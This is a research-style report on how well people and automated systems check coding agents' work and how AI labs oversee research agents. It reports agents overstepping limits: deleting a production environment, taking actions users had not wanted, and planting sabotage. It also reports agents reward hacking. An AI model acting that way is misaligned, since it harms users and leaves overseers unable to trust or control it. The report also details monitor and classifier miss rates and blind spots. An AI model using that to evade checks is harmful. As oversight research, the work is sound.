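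Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%), but few of them accepted the code without checking it. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got.

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
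|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without going through all these steps. The biggest drop comes between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, people misread the evidence on their screen.

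In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault survived, the participant still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Plausible presentation may contribute to this confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. More time probably helps, but part of the difference is the time it takes to fix a fault after finding it. What people checked also seems to matter. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted after that, though they were no more likely to do extra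 ones.

The experiment doesn't show that pressure makes review worse. Everyone supervised one agent, the stakes were low, and nobody reviewed comparable code by a human author. The experiment also complicates the case for more review. If a reviewer catches only four of ten hidden faults, skipping the review lets all ten through instead of six. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than it would be if reviewers caught nearly everything.

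People don't necessarily review code less carefully when they think AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues gave 32 software practitioners four short files to review and tracked their eye movements. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and switched the labels between participants. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, and scanned them as closely as the others. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the reviewers found. Reviewers also had up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines and no other work waiting, so the results show how people review when they have time.

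### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists studied people who supervise machines that usually work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators. The operator no longer runs the process but must still notice when something goes wrong and take over.

Errors are hard to notice because little happens most of the time. Bainbridge, quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

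Taking over is difficult because people lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved an industrial process to a new setting smoothly and with very few actions, while inexperienced operators kept overshooting the target. An experienced operator who only monitors may gradually become more like an inexperienced one.

Something similar could happen to programmers. In the experiment with planted faults, people who rated themselves as advanced in Python fixed 57% of the hidden faults, compared with 17% for beginners. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". If delegation erodes the skills needed for review, careful reviewers may come to catch fewer faults even if they spend just as long reading. However, participants in the experiment who often delegated work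 to agents caught about as many faults as those who seldom did, which is mild evidence against rapid loss of skill, though from a small group at one point in time.

A skilled, alert person can also miss errors because their attention is elsewhere. In this research, complacency means checking an automated system too little because it normally works. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explains complacency in terms of attention, with people giving less of it to whatever the machine is handling.

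In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched for faults. People whose system had constant reliability soon became much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures well whether or not the reliability changed. A developer with five agents is like the people who had other tasks, because while she checks one agent, the other four always give her something else to do.

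Trust may also return quickly after people see an agent fail. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

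### Faults that become rare

As agents make fewer errors, the remaining ones also become harder to catch, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

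This happens partly because people who rarely find a target learn to expect not to find one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that there is nothing there, and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Wolfe's team tried several remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.

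When better agents make faults rarer, reviewers can miss a larger share of them and still miss fewer in total. In 10,000 images, people would miss 350 of 5,000 targets at the higher target rate and 30 of 100 at the lower one. Targets become 50 times rarer, but missed targets only about 12 times rarer. It is dangerous to assume that reviewers will keep catching the same share. Someone who expected them to miss 7% of the 100 rare targets would plan for 7 misses instead of 30.

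It is also unclear how far this applies to code. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in a medical search task, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Both groups were scanning pictures for something they could recognise, whereas finding a bug usually takes several minutes of reasoning. If the effect does apply to code, people would catch fewer than 39% of the faults in a good agent's work, because faults there are rarer than in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where a third of the tasks contained one that was hidden.

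### Tired supervisors

Fatigue could make all of this worse. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey in which people reported being less productive when they used more than three AI tools also asked about exhaustion. Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues found that heavy use or constant monitoring of AI can cause a mental fatigue they call "brain fry", which they link to more errors and a greater wish to quit. They published the result in *Harvard Business Review*, and BCG announced it in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026).

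The survey asked workers whether they had ever felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those using AI said yes. The share was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro. Workers with this "brain fry" reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones than other workers, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business*. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* defines major errors as those that affect safety or change an outcome, rather than typos.

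People whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight also reported more fatigue, but the survey can't establish that supervising agents tires people or that tired people then make serious mistakes. Respondents answered only once, so the data can't show whether the fatigue came before the errors. A badly run job may also cause all three, by giving someone too many tools to watch, exhausting them and leading them to make mistakes. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue, and anyone who blames AI for a bad month may remember more of the AI's mistakes.

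The error figures are also self-reported, and they rest on a small group of about 210 people (14% of 1,488). They compare people with and without brain fry, not people who supervise many agents with people who supervise few. BCG also sells advice on how companies should adopt AI, so it has a reason to publicise a problem that better management could solve. The survey is reasonable evidence that some workers find supervising AI exhausting, but weak evidence about how many errors they let through.

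### The Amazon outages

The best-known failures blamed on poorly supervised AI are outages at Amazon in late 2025 and early 2026. The *Financial Times*, citing four unnamed people, reported that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that there had been at least two such outages and that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

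Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had set up access permissions wrongly. It said that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that the second outage never happened. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

Both accounts of the December incident could be true. Wrong permissions could have allowed the agent to do the damage, and a person checking the action first could have prevented it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently thought an extra human check would help.

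In March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

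Amazon also disputes reports of what followed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says that less experienced engineers now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing such a rule. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has published no data that would let outsiders check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

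The deleted line is some evidence, because Amazon staff wrote it for colleagues rather than for the press. But it was an early diagnosis, and nobody has published how the changes behind these incidents were reviewed, or whether Amazon's engineers had been reviewing less. The December outage resembles the deletion of PocketOS's database. In both cases, the agent reportedly did the damage while working, before there was finished work to review, so careful review of pull requests would not have prevented either.

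### Which errors could be getting through

Judging by the company's records, the fall in human review probably didn't cause a large increase in changes that broke quickly and obviously, at least with automated reviewers examining most of the code. If developers had reverted 20% of unreviewed changes, ten times the rate for reviewed ones, the fall in human review would have raised the overall revert rate from 4% to almost 8%. Other improvements would then have had to halve that rate to keep the figures flat.

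A moderate increase in the same kind of failure is still possible. Even if the share of pull requests that were reverted stayed constant, 3.1 times as many pull requests would mean about 3.1 times as many reverts. Shipping more working code as well would not help customers who run into failures caused by the bad changes.

The evidence includes very little about security flaws, code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, or teams that no longer understand their own systems. Nobody at the company measured these problems, and the experiments were too short for them to appear.

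The errors most likely to be getting through are in agent-written code that passes its tests but breaks a requirement nobody wrote down. Automated reviewers may have no information about that requirement. People miss most hidden faults even when shown the requirement, and a developer can't revert a faulty change until someone notices the error.

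## Which tools, prices and working rules keep checking in step with delegation?

A remedy could lead people to start fewer tasks, write better instructions or check results more carefully. Tools that make it easier to manage several agents don't necessarily have any of these effects, and may mainly help people run more agents.

### Dashboards

Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research built ParallelPilot, which has been tested unusually carefully for a tool of this kind. Its planning screen warns when two tasks would change the same file or when one depends on another. A log records each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

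Fifteen of the 16 developers who worked both with and without the tool rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel agents. Each project had six tasks.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 (63% more) |
| Developers who finished all six tasks | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
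| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents had finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. More importantly, the developers did not have to review any code. The researchers confirmed that completed tasks corresponded to real changes, but they didn't measure how many faults those changes contained. The experiment shows that a dashboard can help people delegate more, but not that it helps them check better.

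Some comments suggest that developers may check less with the tool. One said the plan made them "less likely to ask follow-up questions in the terminal and deeply inspect". Two others said that working out what each agent was doing without the tool refreshed their memory of the work. Asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it. The researchers suggest giving people a quick way to get from an agent's status to the code and the evidence behind it, but they have not tested this yet.

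Alerts might improve checking if they flagged suspicious work instead of stalled agents. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of developers missed sabotage by an agent. Explicit warnings from a monitor apparently helped, but 56% of the developers who were warned still accepted the malicious code.

### A limit on unreviewed work

A more direct remedy is to stop people from starting tasks when they have too much left to review. *The Orchestration Tax is You* borrows the idea of backpressure from computing, where a program that produces work slows down when the program receiving it falls behind. The essay advises running only as many agents as you can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number. This is one practitioner's advice and is not based on a test.

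A simple version of the rule is:

> Count every task that is running or waiting for review. Start another only if the count is below the limit.

The rule has to count running tasks because they will soon need review too. If it counted only finished tasks, someone could start ten agents while the review queue was empty.

The developer in the first example needs 5 minutes to specify a task and 10 to review it, and the agent works alone for 20 minutes in between. The table shows what different limits would do.

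| Limit on open tasks | Tasks accepted per hour | Time from starting a task to accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 35 minutes |
| 2 | 3.4 | 35 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 45 minutes |
| 6 | 4 | 90 minutes |

The best limit here is three, her fan-out of 2.3 rounded up, because it already keeps her fully occupied. A higher limit makes each task take longer without getting any more work accepted.

Without a limit, she might try to keep five agents busy. Each would need a new instruction every 25 minutes, and writing all five would take her the full 25 minutes, leaving no time for review. Every hour, she would start 12 tasks that need two hours of review in total.

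People can get around the rule by approving changes without reading them, which frees a place just as well as reviewing them does. This would be more tempting if their employer also set a target for merged pull requests. People could also combine several jobs into one large task, which would be harder to review. Spot checks or planted errors could discourage careless approval, and a team could limit the size of each change.

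A personal limit also doesn't protect colleagues if a task stops counting once the developer opens a pull request, because she can keep her own list short while her team's queue grows. To prevent this, the team would have to count each change until a colleague had accepted it. Some practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues proposed controls on the review queue and rules about what evidence a risky change must include, but the survey didn't test whether these work.

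### When to review in batches

*The Orchestration Tax is You* recommends reviewing finished tasks in one sitting. This works well with a limit on how many tasks are in the batch, but it is risky if later tasks build on earlier ones that nobody has checked.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this risk in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They turned the histories of 140 software projects into 280 chains of 20 requests and gave them to ten coding agents. The agents started each request from the code they had left after the previous one. They never learned whether they had passed the hidden tests.

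On average, agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests ended with every test passing. Much of this drop is arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Mistakes also spread, with requests that started from broken code failing about twice as often as those that started from working code. Agents later fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

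Telling agents that verification had failed and giving them one chance to fix the problem before the next request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. It also made them somewhat more likely to break something that had been working. The failure message came from tests that already defined the right answer, so a human reviewer who misses some faults would probably help less.

It therefore seems sensible to batch the review of unrelated tasks, and to check a change before asking an agent to build on it.

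### More scrutiny for actions that are hard to undo

Most proposals for saving attention have people check some actions less so that they can check others more. Reversibility is a useful guide to which ones need checking, because a person can often judge whether an action can be undone before knowing whether the agent has made a mistake. In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, for example, a user lets an agent read a calendar freely but requires approval before it sends an invitation.

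Another option is to ask people to approve the whole plan instead of every step. Claude Code's Plan Mode shows users what the agent intends to do and lets them edit the plan before approving it. This should mainly improve the specification, since users can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, and they reject far more plans than commands. It will probably also encourage the shortcut that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed, where people check the plan and then assume that the agent followed it.

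For finished code, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* recommends cheaper automated review for small, simple changes, and stronger models plus careful human review for large changes that mix several kinds of work. AI reviewers miss more bugs in these large, mixed changes, but the researchers didn't test whether teams that review code this way let fewer errors through.

### Letting software approve routine actions

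Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code applies the same principle to an agent's actions as it works. As Anthropic describes it, the agent can read and search files without approval because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project because the user can undo those edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or sending data over the internet, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks them.

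The classifier works in two passes. The first quickly decides whether to allow an action and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second pass reasons about it more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

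| Anthropic's test | Error rate after the first pass | Error rate after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% in tests with the safety company Apollo Research.

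In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Vague instructions, such as those a busy person might write, therefore make automated approval less reliable too, because they give the software less information about what the user has agreed to.

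An independent test produced much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Such an edit may be easy to undo through the project's history, but it can still do harm if it changes the settings of a live system. The scenarios were meant to be hard, so the 81% figure does not show how auto mode performs in everyday use.

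The fairest comparison for auto mode is with manual approval as people actually practice it. Auto mode caught 89% of the planted commands that most of Anthropic's paid testers approved. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of those using auto mode and 6.3% of those using manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even so, auto mode is probably an improvement for someone who has stopped reading approval requests, though Anthropic says it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

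Referring risky actions to a person helps only if that person pays attention. Yan's participants still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions when software had handled the safer actions.

Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode also ship about 25% more pull requests, although productive teams may simply be more likely to adopt it. If auto mode does cause some of the increase, it relieves people of one kind of checking but gives them more pull requests to review.

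### Letting software review finished work

Automated review is the only remedy here that could grow as fast as delegation, and its price is low enough to allow that. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) spent about 9 cents per review with Claude Opus 5.5. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, an earlier model's longer reviews of larger changes cost $2.97 each, as much as about three minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

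Estimates of how well AI models review code vary widely. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best reviewer named a known bug among its top five comments for 72% of changes, up from 48% for a model released about five months earlier. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best systems caught only about a third of known defects. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time.

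These tests measured different things. Naming a bug somewhere in a list of five comments is easier than deciding whether to accept a change, and the 72% figure doesn't account for false alarms. Two of the three systems in *CR-Bench-v2* couldn't run the code they were reviewing. A team that wants to merge changes without human review needs an automated reviewer that can reliably accept or reject them.

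Shen and colleagues tested that ability on 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. The share of wrong changes accepted ranged from 45% at the best setting to 78% at the worst. About 9% of reviews of correct changes were false alarms. All three models accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low effort.

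However, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. This may make the reviewers look worse than they are, but reviewers face the same problem when a busy person writes a vague specification.

The same problem may help explain why review agents did up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs were impossible to spot without knowing the project. On public code, people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. The agents opened the file containing the bug in 96% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56%.

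Teams can easily overestimate an automated reviewer if they judge it by its comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8% of the known defects. A developer who sees mostly sensible comments may reasonably conclude that the tool is catching most problems, and check less herself. Running it on old changes with known bugs would give her a better estimate of how many it misses.

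### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

When one AI system reviews code written by another, both may miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and especially overrate models from the same company.

Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. The number of independent judges that such a group is worth is approximately

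number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Using a different model for the second review may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 57%. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the outside model may just have been a better reviewer. The study used older models and some of its records were incomplete, so it is weak evidence for mixing models.

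Tests and other checks that run the program are a more promising source of independence. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, agents reviewing code used only about 8% of their steps to run it and otherwise mostly read and searched. But when an agent writes tests for its own code, the tests can repeat its misunderstanding. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents often submitted faulty work because their own tests had passed.

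### Prices, defaults and screens

The table lists four possible changes to prices and screens meant to reduce the feeling that an idle agent is a waste. The reasoning behind them is plausible, but it isn't evidence that they would work.

| Change | Intended effect | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Let unused quota carry over | People don't invent tasks just before a reset | People save quota and then run many agents at once |
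| Charge for each use | People skip tasks that aren't worth the price | People also economise on automated review |
| Make automated checks free | Saving money is no longer a reason to skip them | People rely on them too much |
| Show work awaiting review before idle agents | People finish checking before they start more | People approve changes to clear the list |

Letting unused quota carry over would help someone like Woolf, who rushed to find projects before a reset. Companies would probably need to cap how much could accumulate, or weekly quotas would no longer spread out people's use. But someone who never uses their full quota would soon reach the cap, and their unused quota would expire again. A cheaper plan or a refund for unused quota would suit them better, because leaving an agent idle would then save money.

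Metered pricing can discourage checking because the bill includes the cost of a second agent's review but not the cost of a missed error. A company could charge for the work but not for the checking. Anthropic did something like this in August 2026, when it stopped charging subscribers for the tokens that auto mode's classifier uses. It hasn't published evidence that this led anyone to check more, and the change also makes it cheaper to leave agents running.

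Defaults probably reach more people than advice does, because many users never change them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Auto mode gives some protection to people who would otherwise have turned approvals off. It also suspends rules that users have written to approve almost any command in advance. But careful users who accept the new default may check the agent's work less than they used to.

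ParallelPilot's researchers suspect that it drew attention to idle agents and stalled work, and away from whether busy agents were doing the right thing. A screen built for checking could instead list the changes awaiting review, riskiest first, and show how many changes the user had accepted without opening. It wouldn't need to show idle agents while the list was long.

### The case for giving up human review

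*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people shouldn't try to keep pace with coding agents. Reviewers can't read as fast as agents write, so the queue grows until review becomes a formality. A person who approves code because it looks right and passes its tests adds little assurance anyway. Monperrus proposes having a separate agent review every change and involving people only when that agent is uncertain or the change is risky enough.

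The criticism of human review is largely fair. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of hidden faults, even though they had just one agent to supervise and no queue. Making everyone read everything would be slow, and people would still miss a lot.

The case for the replacement is weaker. Monperrus presents no new data and relies heavily on agents' success at programming tasks. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that being good at writing code doesn't make a model good at judging it.

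The strongest objection is that the plan depends on agents calling a person when one is needed. An agent that has misjudged a wrong change as correct is unlikely to do so, and the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same kinds of flaw it tends to write, and suggests requiring several independent reviewers to agree. But Hossain and colleagues' results show that such agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

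*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* concludes that current evidence supports removing people only from narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. Monperrus would also keep people involved in high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, so the two papers differ mainly on how much work falls outside those categories.

Monperrus also makes an exception for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. This exception could be very large, and neither people nor software can easily tell which changes it covers, because a missing requirement leaves no trace in the code. People can make it smaller by using some of the time they save on review to write down what the software must do and turn as much of that as possible into tests. Software can then run those tests on every change, however many agents are working.

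## How do AI laboratories supervise the agents that do their own research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Their agents also run experiments and analyse the results, so they help build the models that will replace them. The laboratories publish figures on how much their agents do and how often people step in, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, none has published a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce.

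### Why unread work matters more here

An ordinary software company can usually undo a bad change once someone notices it, but an AI laboratory may not be able to, because fixing faulty code or data doesn't change a model already trained with it. Suppose an agent writes the program that removes test questions from a model's training data, and the program misses some. The model will then score too well on those tests, and staff will overestimate its abilities. To correct this, the laboratory would have to find the fault and then retrain the model. Bodkin and colleagues warn that some such faults may be impossible to detect in the finished model.

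Agents sometimes reward hack, meaning they get a good score without doing the task properly, and people who don't read the work are less likely to notice. Laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, so rules that apply only at public release come too late to catch reward hacking during that internal use.

The people who would check the agents' work are short of time. TechSpot reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that big development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. The interviews don't cover review, so they are evidence of pressure but not of its effect on checking. Laboratories also have a lot to gain from delegating. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in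 which AI helps to build its own successors, a major factor in the company's progress. A laboratory that slows down to read everything its agents produce gives up some of that progress, while its rivals may not.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck" in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The essay later says that this has already begun and that review "has become a new bottleneck".

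By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. Engineers who no longer write code have more time to read it, but probably not eight times as much. If an engineer went from one hour of review a day to six, she would have a quarter less time for each line.

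An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. People had missed all of those bugs, so the tool is a useful addition to human review. The test doesn't show how many bugs would get through if people stopped reading the changes themselves.

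Anthropic also says that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Like Anthropic's earlier staff figures, these are consistent with people checking less because agents have improved. Claude again judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session counts as a success only if it needed no correction, so the rate could also rise if people stopped noticing mistakes. One employee told colleagues about days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

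In September 2026 Anthropic published more figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

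To get the 26% figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then looked into how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included an earlier assessment of how far AI had automated the company's research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and didn't ask detailed enough questions. The newer figure draws on work records, which should make it more reliable than a survey. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these measurements.

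The September figures also cover how Anthropic watches its agents. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it handled more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, go to a person. This could be enough to find the worst behaviour if the software ranks the transcripts well. But the first system looks for dangerous actions, and the second probably does much the same, so neither is likely to catch an agent that draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

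### Managing by exception

In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published "Steps of AI Adoption", a guide to how organisations hand more work to agents. He put Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues say step 3 relies on automated reviews and control over what agents receive, and people step in only when something unusual happens. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception".

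Nobody can supervise that many agents by reading, so the person in charge depends on software to bring her the right exceptions.

How well laboratories can supervise their research agents depends on how easily software can check the agents' results. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how one researcher directed dozens of agents that wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A computer verified every step, so the researcher didn't have to. A person still had to make sure that the agents were proving the right statement, but that takes far less reading than checking the proof.

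Most AI research has no such checker, so people have to rely on a score instead. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. After a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But Anthropic says the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The high score was therefore a poor guide to whether the method would work where the company needed it, and finding that out took people or further experiments.

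Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes the intended division of labour as people setting the strategy and Claude doing the work. There is some evidence that human steering still helps. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session off course, and a Claude judge preferred the best model's suggested next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

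### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two OpenAI researchers have said publicly that they or their colleagues have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A researcher who posts as roon wrote that there is "really no choice" but to have one copy of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

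These are individual views, so they don't show how common the habit is at OpenAI. The company's figures cover productivity, the speed of experiments, and how often agents succeed or need a person to intervene on tasks of different lengths. The intervention figures come closest to measuring supervision, but a researcher who hasn't opened the code can still send work back because the result looks odd.

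Google DeepMind describes more human involvement than Anthropic does. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of the laboratory's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic estimated how automated various kinds of research work are. If Claude "leads" a task while a person corrects its course, DeepMind could well count that task as steered by a person. Steering can also mean anything from writing a single sentence to reviewing the code line by line.

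### Asking people to explain the work

None of these figures would reveal a team that approves its agents' work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose finding such teams through comprehension audits, which resemble oral exams. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

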